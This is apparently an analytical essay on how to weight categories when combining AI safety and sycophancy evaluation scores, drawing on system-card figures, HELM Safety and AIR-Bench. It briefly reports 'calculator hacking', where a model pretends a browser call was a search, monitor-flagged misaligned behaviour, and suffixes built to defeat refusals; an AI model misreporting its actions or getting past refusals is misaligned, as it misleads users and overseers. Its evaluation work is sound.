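The items in each category must also be typical of it, because traffic shares correct the mix of categories but not the difficulty of the items within them. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the harassment items in the stress-test set and in 0.0634% of real turns, so an evaluator would have to multiply the test rate by about 0.3% to get the real one. If all the real failures came from conversations as difficult as the test items, 0.3% would be the share of conversations that difficult. An evaluator can't find that share by counting topics, because it differs from the share of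 conversations in which harassment could come up.

A developer with past data can instead estimate the relationship between the two rates. Williams and colleagues used data from three earlier models to predict GPT-5.4's failure frequency in each category from its stress-test result. For harassment, they predicted 47.6 failures per 100,000 turns, reasonably close to the actual 63.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, their prediction was far too low, at 0.7 against an actual 11.4, because GPT-5.4 had passed every item in the stress-test set.

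### GPT-5's sycophancy scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes measurements of sycophancy from a test and from real use. It covers gpt-5-main, the fast model that answered most questions in ChatGPT, and gpt-5-thinking, a slower reasoning model.

| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Change in prevalence in real use, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
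| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | |

The offline score comes from a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and that, in OpenAI's words, "could elicit a bad response", so GPT-4o's score of 0.145 doesn't mean that 14.5% of its replies in ChatGPT were sycophantic. The prevalence figures come from a random sample of replies in early A/B tests, which compare models on live traffic, so they satisfy the sampling premise, at least for the users in those tests. However, they are relative changes without a starting level. A 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.031%.

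The offline score fell by 64% between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, which is close to the falls in real use. This is some evidence that the offline set detects the right kind of change, but the offline score still doesn't measure how often sycophancy occurs in real use, because two measures can fall by the same proportion even when one is hundreds of times larger than the other. During training, OpenAI rewarded the models for low sycophancy scores on representative conversations. If the grader used in training resembled the ones used for these measurements, both the offline and real-use results could overstate the improvement.

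The same change of model reduced sycophancy by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users, perhaps because the two groups ask for different things. The frequency of a behaviour therefore depends on both the model and its users, so another company that builds a product on the model can't assume that ChatGPT's figures apply to its own customers.

### Estimating frequency before release

An A/B test measures real use, but only after some users have received the new model. OpenAI has since developed a way to estimate frequencies beforehand. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the steps were:

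1. Take de-identified conversations that broadly represent recent traffic with the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.
2. Remove the last reply in each conversation and have GPT-5.5 write a new one.
3. Label the new replies automatically for violations of each policy.
4. Report the share of replies with a violation as the expected frequency.

This is a micro average over turns. For harassment, the estimate was about 0.056% of turns, whereas GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of the harassment items in the stress-test set.

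OpenAI calls the method experimental and acknowledges that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. It tested for bias by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own past conversations. The new replies should have broken the rules about as often as the originals, but the rates differed. OpenAI says errors may arise because traffic and the software that processes it change over time, and because the researchers can't fully reconstruct the context of each conversation. The estimates also leave out safeguards outside the model, so OpenAI expects the real rates to be lower. In a parallel evaluation of deception, removing personal details from the conversations may have led the grader to wrongly flag some replies as fabrications.

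Williams and colleagues later tested the method against what happened after release. They had fixed their final predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at its production data. The results were mixed:

- Across 60 combinations of category and model, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are far more common than others under every model.
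- Simply assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well for GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, and its average error was no lower.
- In 13 cases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these and the stress-test set in seven.
- The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The prediction was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 35.2.

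The comparison of directions is the best evidence that representative items add something. Still, three of the stress-test set's six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any item, so the set could only predict no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the stress-test set seven times, which is too small a difference to be sure of.

The conversations are also a random sample of only part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, along with temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may well prefer temporary chats for sensitive matters, so the sample may contain too few of the conversations where sycophancy is most dangerous.

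Another limitation, particularly relevant to sycophancy, is that the new model writes only the last reply, so the earlier ones still come from the old model. If a user's delusion grows over 50 turns of encouragement from the old model, the simulation shows how the new model responds to it, but not whether the new model would have encouraged it too. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were predicting many kinds of failure, and sycophancy was not one of their 20 categories. The closest were reinforcing delusional beliefs and encouraging emotional dependency.

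OpenAI has reported these estimates differently from release to release. It first tried the method for the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), mainly to check for large regressions, and estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000 turns. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the next flagship after GPT-5.5, OpenAI sampled uniformly from eligible GPT-5.5 conversations and estimated 8.6 per 100,000. By then it had changed the method so much that it could no longer fairly check the earlier estimates, so the drop from GPT-5.5's 56 doesn't show that harassment fell by 85%. When OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it predicted about the same overall level of violations.

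OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* lists only evaluations with challenging prompts under disallowed content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also relies on challenging prompts in its section on safe responses to users, and warns readers not to treat the error rates as typical of real traffic. OpenAI also simulated Astra's deployment, but used coding tasks from its own employees. Across 54,218 tasks, its monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). OpenAI treats these results as evidence about internal use, not public use.

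Developers usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators, as OpenAI notes on its alignment blog. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to their release. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is accurate enough for estimating rough frequencies but not for telling two similar models apart.

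### Rare failures with serious consequences

The main objection to weighting by frequency is that a rare but serious failure barely affects the score. In the invented example, delusional beliefs make up 0.1% of relevant use. If model A endorsed all of them instead of 30%, its reweighted score would rise from 13.99% to 14.06%. The score would rise by the same amount if its rate on false factual claims went from 10.0% to 10.1%. This 0.07-point rise is far smaller than the score's standard error of 1.1 points.

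OpenAI said that emotional dependency and mental distress were hard to measure in GPT-5, partly because "while their importance is high, their prevalence currently appears to be low". Williams and colleagues later measured how often such failures occurred in GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 turns, they found 5.2 replies that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, 32.1 that encouraged emotional dependency and 322.3 that fabricated facts. If every failure counted equally, a 10% fall in fabricated facts would offset a sevenfold rise in replies that reinforced such beliefs.

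A low share can still mean a large number of people. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports that another 0.15% of users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, which is over 1.2 million of its more than 800 million weekly users.

Improvements in rare categories are just as hard to see. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update that cut undesired responses in these conversations by 65–80%, which would barely have changed the frequency of undesired responses across all use. A rare category can also improve at a different rate from the rest. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* puts GPT-5's reduction in poor responses to mental health emergencies at more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, while sycophancy overall fell by 69–75%. The two figures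 use different measures and aren't strictly comparable, but a reader couldn't learn from the overall figure alone how responses to emergencies had changed.

Random sampling makes this worse, because it collects so few rare cases. A random sample of 1,000 items would contain one delusional conversation on average, and none 37% of the time. Even OpenAI's samples are too small for still rarer failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. They suggest sampling more of the conversations where failures are likely, then correcting for this in the estimate. The invented evaluation could do the same by keeping its 50 delusional conversations and giving them a combined weight of 0.1%. If the 50 were typical, the evaluator would then have a usable rate for the category and an unbiased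 overall frequency, but the category would still have almost no influence on the headline score.

Defenders of the micro average can reply that it estimates frequency and isn't meant to measure importance. A hospital can count its emergency patients without implying that a sprained wrist is as serious as a heart attack. OpenAI's remark about emotional dependency is likewise consistent, because a failure can be both rare and important. To combine frequency and importance, an evaluator would multiply each category's failure frequency by the harm per failure, which gives expected harm.

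This reply is correct, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the score. Users would encounter sycophancy less often with Model A (14.0%) than with Model B (21.2%), but A isn't necessarily safer, because it endorses delusional beliefs three times as often as B.

It is easy to mistake a low violation rate for low risk. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. It noted that the absolute rate remained low and concluded that the model's overall risk had not materially changed. That may well be right, but the low rate alone can't establish it, because an extra 20 violations per 100,000 turns could be trivial or serious depending on what the replies contained.

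## Counting every category equally

Under the macro average, a rare kind of failure counts as much as a common one. If model A in the invented evaluation endorsed every delusional belief instead of 30% of them, its macro average would rise from 25.0% to 42.5%, while its score weighted by traffic share would rise by only 0.07 points.

The macro average also doesn't depend on how many items the evaluator collects. Suppose the evaluator adds 1,000 more false factual claims, on which both models behave as before. A's micro average falls from 16.5% to 13.25% and B's from 21.0% to 20.5%, although neither model has changed. The macro averages stay at 25.0% and 19.75%. This stability is an advantage when the items aren't a sample of real use.

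### Item counts in HELM Safety

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), combines five existing benchmarks of very different sizes. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues take the mean of the five scores in *HELM Safety*, a macro average that treats each benchmark as one category. The largest, BBQ, has 58,492 questions because it fills each question template with every combination of social groups.

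The leaderboard runs only samples of the two large benchmarks, because the settings in Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* cap each run at 1,000 items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* page lists 999 items from a recent version of the leaderboard. The lab also lists 995 items for *Anthropic Red Team*, 400 for *HarmBench*, 450 for *XSTest* and 100 for *SimpleSafetyTests*.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Full size | Items run | Weight if pooled at full size | Weight if pooled as run |
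|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social stereotypes in multiple-choice answers | 58,492 | 999 | 59.5% | 33.9% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Replies to people trying to provoke harmful output | 38,961 | 995 | 39.6% | 33.8% |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and answering unsafe ones | 450 | 450 | 0.5% | 15.3% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, such as help with cybercrime | 321 | 400 | 0.3% | 13.6% |
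| SimpleSafetyTests | Blunt requests involving severe harm | 100 | 100 | 0.1% | 3.4% |

(Kaiyom and colleagues give 321 prompts for HarmBench, fewer than the leaderboard now runs. Using 400 instead changes none of the results below to three decimals.)

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI, retrieved the scores of six models in November 2025. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.91 and xAI's Grok 4 averaged 0.84, where a higher score means a safer model. The next table shows both averages recomputed from the five published benchmark results under different item counts.

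| How the benchmarks are combined | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Macro average | 0.906 | 0.838 |
| Pooled as run | 0.918 | 0.877 |
| Pooled at full size | 0.949 | 0.946 |
| Pooled as run, without AnthropicRedTeam | 0.887 | 0.835 |
| Pooled at full size, without AnthropicRedTeam | 0.929 | 0.937 |

Llama's lead over Grok is 6.8 points in the macro average and 4.1 points when the items run are pooled. When the full benchmarks are pooled, it shrinks to 0.3 points, which is too small to interpret because the published scores have only two decimals. If the leaderboard had never included AnthropicRedTeam, BBQ would supply 98.5% of the full-size pool. Llama's 26-point lead on HarmBench would then barely affect the average, and Grok would probably lead because it scored a point higher on BBQ (0.94 against 0.93).

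The cap of 1,000 is a sensible way to limit the cost of running the models, but under a micro average it would also determine how much stereotypes count relative to help with cybercrime. None of the five benchmarks is a sample of real use, so the argument that pooling estimates a frequency doesn't apply here either. For HELM Safety, the macro average is clearly better than the micro average.

### Equal weights as a default

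Equal weights need a justification beyond the case against weighting by item count. The usual one is that they are a reasonable default when the evaluator knows of nothing better, and a well-known result from psychology can be cited in support.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared ways of combining several measurements to predict an outcome. One study used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students. Weights estimated by regression on half the students gave predictions that correlated at 0.38 with the ratings of the other half. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. Dawes reports both figures for three sets of people, and equal weights predicted better in two of them. Regression predicted better in the third,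 where it had data on 861 psychiatric patients.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explains why equal weights reduce accuracy so little. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated and standardised (rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). If the best coefficient for a predictor is β and the analyst uses *a* instead, the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains falls by (β − *a*)². Missing the best coefficient by 0.1 therefore lowers the explained variance by only one percentage point. Estimated weights also partly fit the noise in the sample and so do worse on new data, a problem that equal weights avoid.

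These studies have an outcome to predict, so some weights are best and equal weights can come close to them. A sycophancy score usually has no such outcome. Until the evaluator says what the total should measure, no weights are best, and a proof that equal weights lose little accuracy doesn't apply. The outcome has to exist, but it doesn't have to be measurable. Dawes discusses choosing students for their long-term professional success, which nobody can observe in time.

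An evaluator would naturally want the average to track total harm to users. Suppose four categories are equally common in use, uncorrelated across models and equally variable, but a failure in one does 100 times as much harm as a failure in any of the others. The macro average then has a correlation of 0.51 with total harm (103 / (2 × √10,003)), so it is a poor approximation. Equal weights work well as a default when the true weights are fairly similar, or when the categories correlate so strongly that weights hardly matter.

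Equal weights can also be a compromise between people who disagree. Dawes describes a dispute in 1974 over which bullet the Denver police should use. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers to list what mattered: the power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three counts, which the city council accepted.

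Equal weights only partly explain this result. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight. The two risks were also almost perfectly correlated across bullets, so harm to people in effect had two thirds of the weight and stopping power one third. If the policymakers had listed harm as a single concern, harm and stopping power would each have had half.

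### Equal weight is not equal influence

Dawes adds in a footnote that weighting variables such as test scores and grades equally makes no sense unless the analyst standardises them first. Test scores vary by hundreds of points and grades by one or two, so the test scores would almost entirely determine the average. Rates all run from 0 to 1, so this problem is easy to overlook, but some rates can still vary much more than others, as in the HELM Safety scores from the Future of Life Institute.

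| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.982 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.914 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.866 |
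| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.838 |
| **Range** | **0.58** | **0.08** | **0.06** | **0.04** | **0.04** | **0.144** |

Each benchmark has a weight of 20%. A category's influence on the differences between models can be measured by

influence of c = Cov(w_c × r_c, S) / Var(S)

where the covariance and variance run across models. These shares sum to 1, and HarmBench's is 0.82. With 0.40 on HarmBench, Grok would have stayed behind Llama even with perfect scores on the other four benchmarks, since (0.40 + 4) / 5 is only 0.88.

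The order of the models would still be almost the same without HarmBench. On the other four benchmarks, GPT-5 and Claude tie at 0.983, followed by Gemini, Llama, R1 and Grok. But without HarmBench, the gap between first and last would shrink from 14.4 points to 3.5. A model that did badly on HarmBench and well elsewhere would therefore have had no chance of ranking highly.

An evaluator who wanted each benchmark to have equal influence could standardise the scores before averaging. This would keep the same order but put Gemini practically level with Claude, instead of 5.6 points behind. But the standard deviations depend on which models are in the table, so adding one weak model would change the scores of all the others. Standardising also magnifies noise where models barely differ. One point on XSTest would count about 18 times as much as one point on HarmBench, yet a score of 0.97 on XSTest's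 450 items has a standard error of about 0.8 points. This sampling error accounts for more than a third of the variance between the six models on XSTest.

Whether unequal influence is a fault depends on what the rates mean. If one more failure in a hundred is equally bad on every benchmark, HarmBench should dominate the average, because that is where these models differ. But a rate also depends on how hard the items are. Kaiyom and colleagues compared HarmBench's ordinary prompts with versions that added an automatically generated suffix designed to defeat refusals. GPT-4 Turbo scored 4.9 points higher than GPT-4o mini on the ordinary prompts and 16.3 points lower on the modified ones. At a weight of 20%, HarmBench would raise GPT-4 Turbo's average by 1.0 point relative to GPT-4o mini's with the ordinary prompts, but lower it by 3.3 points with the modified ones. When a category has this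 much influence, changing its items can affect the comparison more than changing the weights.

### The cost in precision

A category with few items has a noisy rate, and weighting categories equally can make the headline score noisier too. If items are independent, the sampling variances of model A's four category rates are 0.00015, 0.00064, 0.0024 and 0.0042. The variance of a weighted average is the sum of these variances, each multiplied by the square of its category's weight. In the macro average every weight is 1/4, so the variance is 0.00046 and the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. In the micro average the weights are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, so the variance is 0.00013 and the standard error is 1.1 points.

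| Category | Items | Standard error of A's rate, in points | Share of micro variance | Share of macro variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false factual claim | 600 | 1.2 | 42% | 2% |
| Praising weak work | 250 | 2.5 | 31% | 9% |
| Siding with the user in a dispute | 100 | 4.9 | 19% | 32% |
| Endorsing a delusional belief | 50 | 6.5 | 8% | 57% |

More than half of the macro average's variance comes from 50 conversations. The 600 factual claims contribute 2%, so collecting more of them would barely reduce the variance.

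This affects the comparison with B, whose standard errors are 1.3 points for the micro average and 1.7 for the macro. Assuming the two models' responses are independent, A's micro lead of 4.5 points has a 95% interval from 1.1 to 7.9. B's macro lead of 5.25 points has a 95% interval from −0.1 to 10.6, which just includes zero. Both models answered the same items, so an item-by-item comparison would usually narrow both intervals. Still, switching to the macro average here replaces a fairly clear result with a less certain one.

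The remedy is to collect more items in the small categories. Increasing the disputes and delusional conversations to 250 each would take 350 extra items and reduce A's macro standard error to about 1.3 points. An evaluator who can choose the sizes from the start could collect 250 items in each category, which gives about the same standard error with the original total of 1,000 items and makes the micro and macro averages identical. If each delusional conversation needs a clinician's help, collecting 250 of them may be too expensive, and the evaluator then has to report a wide interval.

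The micro average's advantage in precision is smaller than these figures suggest if the items within a category are not independent. *Error Components in Grouped Data* makes this point about economics, where researchers often weight groups by size. Doing so is efficient only if the errors within a group are independent, and members of a group tend to share unobserved characteristics. Test items that one person wrote from one template also tend to share such characteristics.

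If the errors of any two items in a category correlate at ρ, then n items provide only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, the 600 factual claims are equivalent to 19 independent items and the 50 delusional conversations to 14. A's standard errors become almost equal, at 4.9 points for the micro average and 5.1 for the macro. These figures apply when the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the particular templates and writers, which is nearly always the case. BBQ's 58,492 questions likewise provide far less information than 58,492 independent ones would.

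### Splitting and merging categories

The main objection to the macro average is that, unlike the micro average, it depends on where the evaluator draws the lines between categories.

Suppose the evaluator divides the 600 false factual claims into history, science, geography and sport, with 150 items in each, and each model has the same rate in all four as it had in the undivided category. With seven categories, A's macro average is (4 × 10 + 20 + 40 + 30) / 7 = 18.6%, and B's is (4 × 20 + 24 + 25 + 10) / 7 = 19.9%. The responses are the same, but B has gone from 5.25 points ahead to 1.3 points behind.

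In general, splitting one of K categories into m parts raises its total weight from 1/K to m / (K + m − 1). Here the weight of factual claims rises from 25% to 57%. Splitting the category into only three parts would have left B ahead by 0.2 points. The split removes B's apparent advantage, but it doesn't justify claiming that A is better, because A's new lead of 1.3 points is smaller than its standard error of 1.9.

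Merging categories has the opposite effect. If the evaluator combined disputes and delusional beliefs into one category of 150 items, A's rate in it would be 36.7% and B's would be 20%. The macro averages over the resulting three categories would be 22.2% for A and 21.3% for B, shrinking B's lead to 0.9 points.

This can happen without deliberate manipulation. Factual claims are easy to divide by topic because encyclopaedias and school subjects already divide them that way, and because researchers have studied them for longer. The macro average therefore gives a subject more weight based on how many labels it happens to have, rather than how many items.

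HELM Safety has a similar problem, because weighting its five benchmarks equally gives unequal weight to the risks they cover. Kaiyom and colleagues list six risks, and most of the benchmarks cover several. If each benchmark's 20% of the score is divided evenly among the risks listed for it, discrimination gets 31% of the weight and violence 26%, while harassment and deception get 9% each. Averaging by risk instead would give each risk 17%.

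### Which level of a taxonomy to equalise

Some benchmarks have categories inside categories, so the evaluator must also choose which level to count equally. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), another benchmark on Stanford's leaderboards, takes its categories from a taxonomy based on eight government frameworks and 16 policies from AI companies. The taxonomy has four levels, with 314 specific risks at the lowest, grouped into 45 categories, then 16, then four.

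The Future of Life Institute published scores for the four top-level groups and an overall average that matches their equally weighted mean. GPT-5 averaged 0.93 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.90. The table below estimates what these averages would have been if the evaluators had counted every category at a lower level equally. Each estimate weights the top-level groups' scores by their shares of the categories at that level.

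| Level with equal weights | Number of categories | System and operational risks | Content safety risks | Societal risks | Legal and rights risks | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.928 | 0.903 |
| 2 | 16 | 12.5% | 31% | 31% | 25% | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 45 | 13% | 38% | 31% | 18% | 0.909 | 0.911 |
| 4 | 314 | 12% | 25% | 17% | 46% | 0.923 | 0.919 |

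GPT-5 leads Claude by 2.5 points at level 1, but the two are virtually tied at every other level. Level 1 gives system and operational risks, where GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude scored 0.81, about twice the weight that the other levels do. Claude scored five points higher on content safety and two points higher on societal risks, and the models tied on legal and rights risks. Scores with two decimals are not precise enough to show which model leads at levels 2 to 4. The gaps at those levels are also approximate, because an exact calculation would need the score for every subcategory.

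*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which introduced the taxonomy, groups risks by their impact on society at level 2, expands those groups at level 3, and lists the detailed risks that policies and regulations explicitly mention at level 4. Equal weights at level 4 therefore favour the kinds of risk that legal texts describe in more detail. Legal and rights risks get 46% of the score because that group contains 145 of the 314 entries, and a regulator who replaced one entry with ten examples would increase the group's weight further. Equal weights at level 1 give a group with two level-2 categories the same weight as a group with five. Level 2 is the most suitable if the aim is to count different kinds of social impact equally, and at that level the benchmark can't distinguish between the two models.

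### Can the evaluator justify the categories?

One reply is to fix the taxonomy before running any models. This prevents an evaluator from trying several divisions and reporting the one that favours a preferred model, and it makes scores comparable over time. The evaluator should fix the level too. But a taxonomy fixed in advance can still be arbitrary. The AIR taxonomy dates from 2024, before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed, so nobody designed it to favour one of them, yet which model ranks higher still depends on the level used.

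Averaging in two steps, as Alrashed and Orabona do, keeps the top-level weights fixed when subcategories change. For example, dividing factual claims into 50 topics would not reduce the weight of delusional beliefs. The evaluator still has to defend the top-level categories.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose a more general solution. The evaluator chooses a measure of distance between tasks, and a formula then sets the weights so that nearby tasks share weight. Adding a near-copy of a task should hardly change the weights of tasks far from it. If the four original sycophancy categories were equally far apart and the four topics very close together, the topics would share roughly the original 25%, and B would keep its lead.

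Berriaud and Wattenhofer found that the most obvious way to split weight among similar tasks doesn't work. Suppose an evaluation has one task about delusions and three nearly identical tasks about false claims. The three should get half the weight between them. If they are equally far from each other, each gets 1/6. But if two are much closer to each other than to the third, the pair counts as one task, so the third gets 1/4 and the other two get 1/8 each. The third task then has twice the weight of each of the others, however similar all three are. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore let weights shift among a new task's near neighbours, so that nearly identical tasks always have nearly the same weight.

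Their method handles duplicates well, but the result depends on the measure of distance, which they leave to the evaluator. History and geography questions are close if distance is based on the kind of mistake, and further apart if it is based on subject. If it is based on how closely models' rates move together, agreeing with false claims and praising weak work might turn out to be near-copies as well. The evaluator then has to defend the distances instead of the categories, which may be easier because people can examine similarity one pair at a time.

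Another reply is that each category should correspond to a distinct mechanism in the model. Sometimes there is evidence of distinct mechanisms. For example, the accuracy prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues tested reduced sycophancy failures but increased validation failures, which is a good reason to keep those two categories separate. Without similar evidence that models give in to false claims about history and geography for different reasons, the evaluator should keep those claims in one category. This rule would block most arbitrary splits. However, it doesn't account for importance, so a mechanism that causes only harmless flattery would get the same weight as one that causes dangerous medical advice.

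The evaluator could instead separate categories by how much harm failures in them cause. This comes closest to what most readers want from a safety score, but it undermines the case for equal weights. An evaluator who separates delusional beliefs from trivia because failures on the first can put a person in hospital has already judged those failures to be more serious.

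## When severity weights are justified

An evaluator who considers failures in some categories more serious than failures in others can assign *severity weights*, which are numbers for how bad each kind of failure is relative to the others. Severity weights make most sense as part of an estimate of *expected harm*, which also depends on how often each kind of failure happens.

### Expected harm

If a failure in category c does harm h_c on average, and p_c and r_c are again the traffic share and the category rate, the expected harm per conversation is

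H = Σ p_c × r_c × h_c

Dividing H by Σ p_c × h_c turns it into a headline score of the usual form, in which category c has the weight p_c × h_c / Σ p_c × h_c. The divisor is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose that in the invented evaluation, agreeing with a false factual claim or praising weak work does 1 unit of harm, siding with the user in a dispute does 2 units, and endorsing a delusional belief does h units. With the traffic shares from earlier, 10,000 relevant conversations would go as follows.

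| Category | Conversations | A's failures | B's failures | Harm per failure | A's harm | B's harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false factual claim | 7,000 | 700 | 1,400 | 1 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Praising weak work | 2,500 | 500 | 600 | 1 | 500 | 600 |
| Siding with the user in a dispute | 490 | 196 | 122.5 | 2 | 392 | 245 |
| Endorsing a delusional belief | 10 | 3 | 1 | h | 3h | h |
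| **Total** | **10,000** | **1,399** | **2,123.5** | | **1,592 + 3h** | **2,245 + h** |

A causes less harm than B when 1,592 + 3h < 2,245 + h, or h < 326.5. A is therefore less harmful unless endorsing a delusional belief is more than 326.5 times as bad as agreeing with a false factual claim. A causes 28% less harm than B at h = 10, but B causes 29% less harm than A at h = 1,000.

The formula also gives the harm ratios implied by an ordinary average. A category's weight w_c matches its share of potential harm if h_c is proportional to w_c / p_c. The macro average gives each category 25%, which would be right if, compared with agreeing with a false claim, praising weak work were 2.8 times as bad, siding with the user 14 times as bad, and endorsing a delusion 700 times as bad. An evaluator who treats the macro average as a measure of harm is assuming these ratios, probably without having considered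 them.

Decision theorists have studied the same problem for classifiers whose mistakes differ in severity. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from the rule that a classifier should choose the label with the lowest expected loss, even when another label is more probable. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. By the same reasoning, a developer can be right to choose B even though it fails more often than A.

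Elkan points out that multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no decision. An evaluator therefore needs only the ratios between the categories' costs, not a unit of harm. Adding the same amount to every cost, including the costs of correct decisions, also changes no decision, because the differences between options stay the same.

The choice of baseline still matters. If a failing reply in category c leaves the user with harm a_c and a good reply leaves the user with harm b_c, the total is

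Σ p_c × b_c + Σ p_c × r_c × (a_c − b_c)

The first sum is the same for every model if their good replies are equally good. So h_c should be how much worse a failing reply is than a good reply in the same conversation.

Baselines are easy to mix by accident. Elkan's example is a cost table published with a German dataset on loan applicants. The table lists a cost to the bank of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. But turning someone away has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not they would have repaid. The 5 is an actual loss and the 1 is a missed profit, so the two numbers have different baselines. If the bank makes one decision of each of the four kinds, it ends up 8 units poorer than if it makes four loans that are all repaid, but the table puts the difference at 6. An evaluator would make a similar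 mistake by measuring the severity of an endorsed delusion against a reply that persuades the user to see a doctor, but the severity of an endorsed factual error against the user never having asked.

### Severity without frequency

An evaluator without traffic data might weight the category rates by severity alone:

S = Σ h_c × r_c / Σ h_c

This measures *harm per exposure*, the expected harm if a user is equally likely to bring each kind of conversation. In the example, the numerators are 110 + 30h for A and 94 + 10h for B (with rates in percent). B has the better score for every h, even if endorsing a delusion does no harm (h = 0), because siding with the user in disputes now has twice the weight of agreeing with false claims instead of a fraction of it.

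An evaluator sometimes needs to measure harm per exposure. A clinic choosing a chatbot for patients with psychosis would care mostly about what happens once a delusional belief comes up. The clinic could also weight categories by how often they come up among its own patients, but it would then need a rough estimate of each category's share of their conversations. For a general-purpose product, weighting by severity alone treats 10 delusional conversations and the 7,000 conversations about false claims as if they were equally common.

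Using the number of test items in place of traffic data causes a similar error. Suppose the evaluator multiplies each item's score by its severity weight and pools the items, and the categories make up 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the pool. Expected harm would be 0.19 + 0.015h for A and 0.23 + 0.005h for B. B would have the lower expected harm if endorsing a delusion were more than 4 times as bad as agreeing with a false claim, instead of 327 times. The threshold is lower by a factor of about 80 because the evaluator included 50 delusional conversations to measure that category's rate with some precision.

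Frequency can also be counted twice if the evaluator asks experts how serious a problem each category is, because they may well take into account how common it is. Suppose an endorsed delusion is 1,000 times as bad as an endorsed false claim. Total potential harm per 10,000 conversations is then 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 for delusions and 7,000 for false claims, so an expert thinking about total harm would call delusions 1.4 times as serious. If the evaluator then multiplied by traffic share, delusions would barely affect the score, and A would win although B causes less harm. The evaluator should instead ask how serious a single failure is, given that it has already happened.

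### The score must serve a decision about harm

Severity weights make a score worse for other purposes. With h = 1,000, model A's normalised score is 22.4%, but it fails in only 14.0% of relevant conversations, so a reader who wants to know how often users encounter sycophancy would get too high a figure. The score would also be less useful to a researcher testing whether a training method makes a model more eager to please. Almost half the weight would rest on 50 conversations, and the noise from those could hide even a large effect on the other categories.

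The decision also determines what counts as harm. A company choosing a tutoring product might consider an endorsed factual error worse than praise for a weak essay, while a publisher choosing a tool to screen manuscripts might think the opposite. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) make this point about machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, and recommend recording each error separately so that people can later calculate scores that weight each type of error by how much it matters for their task.

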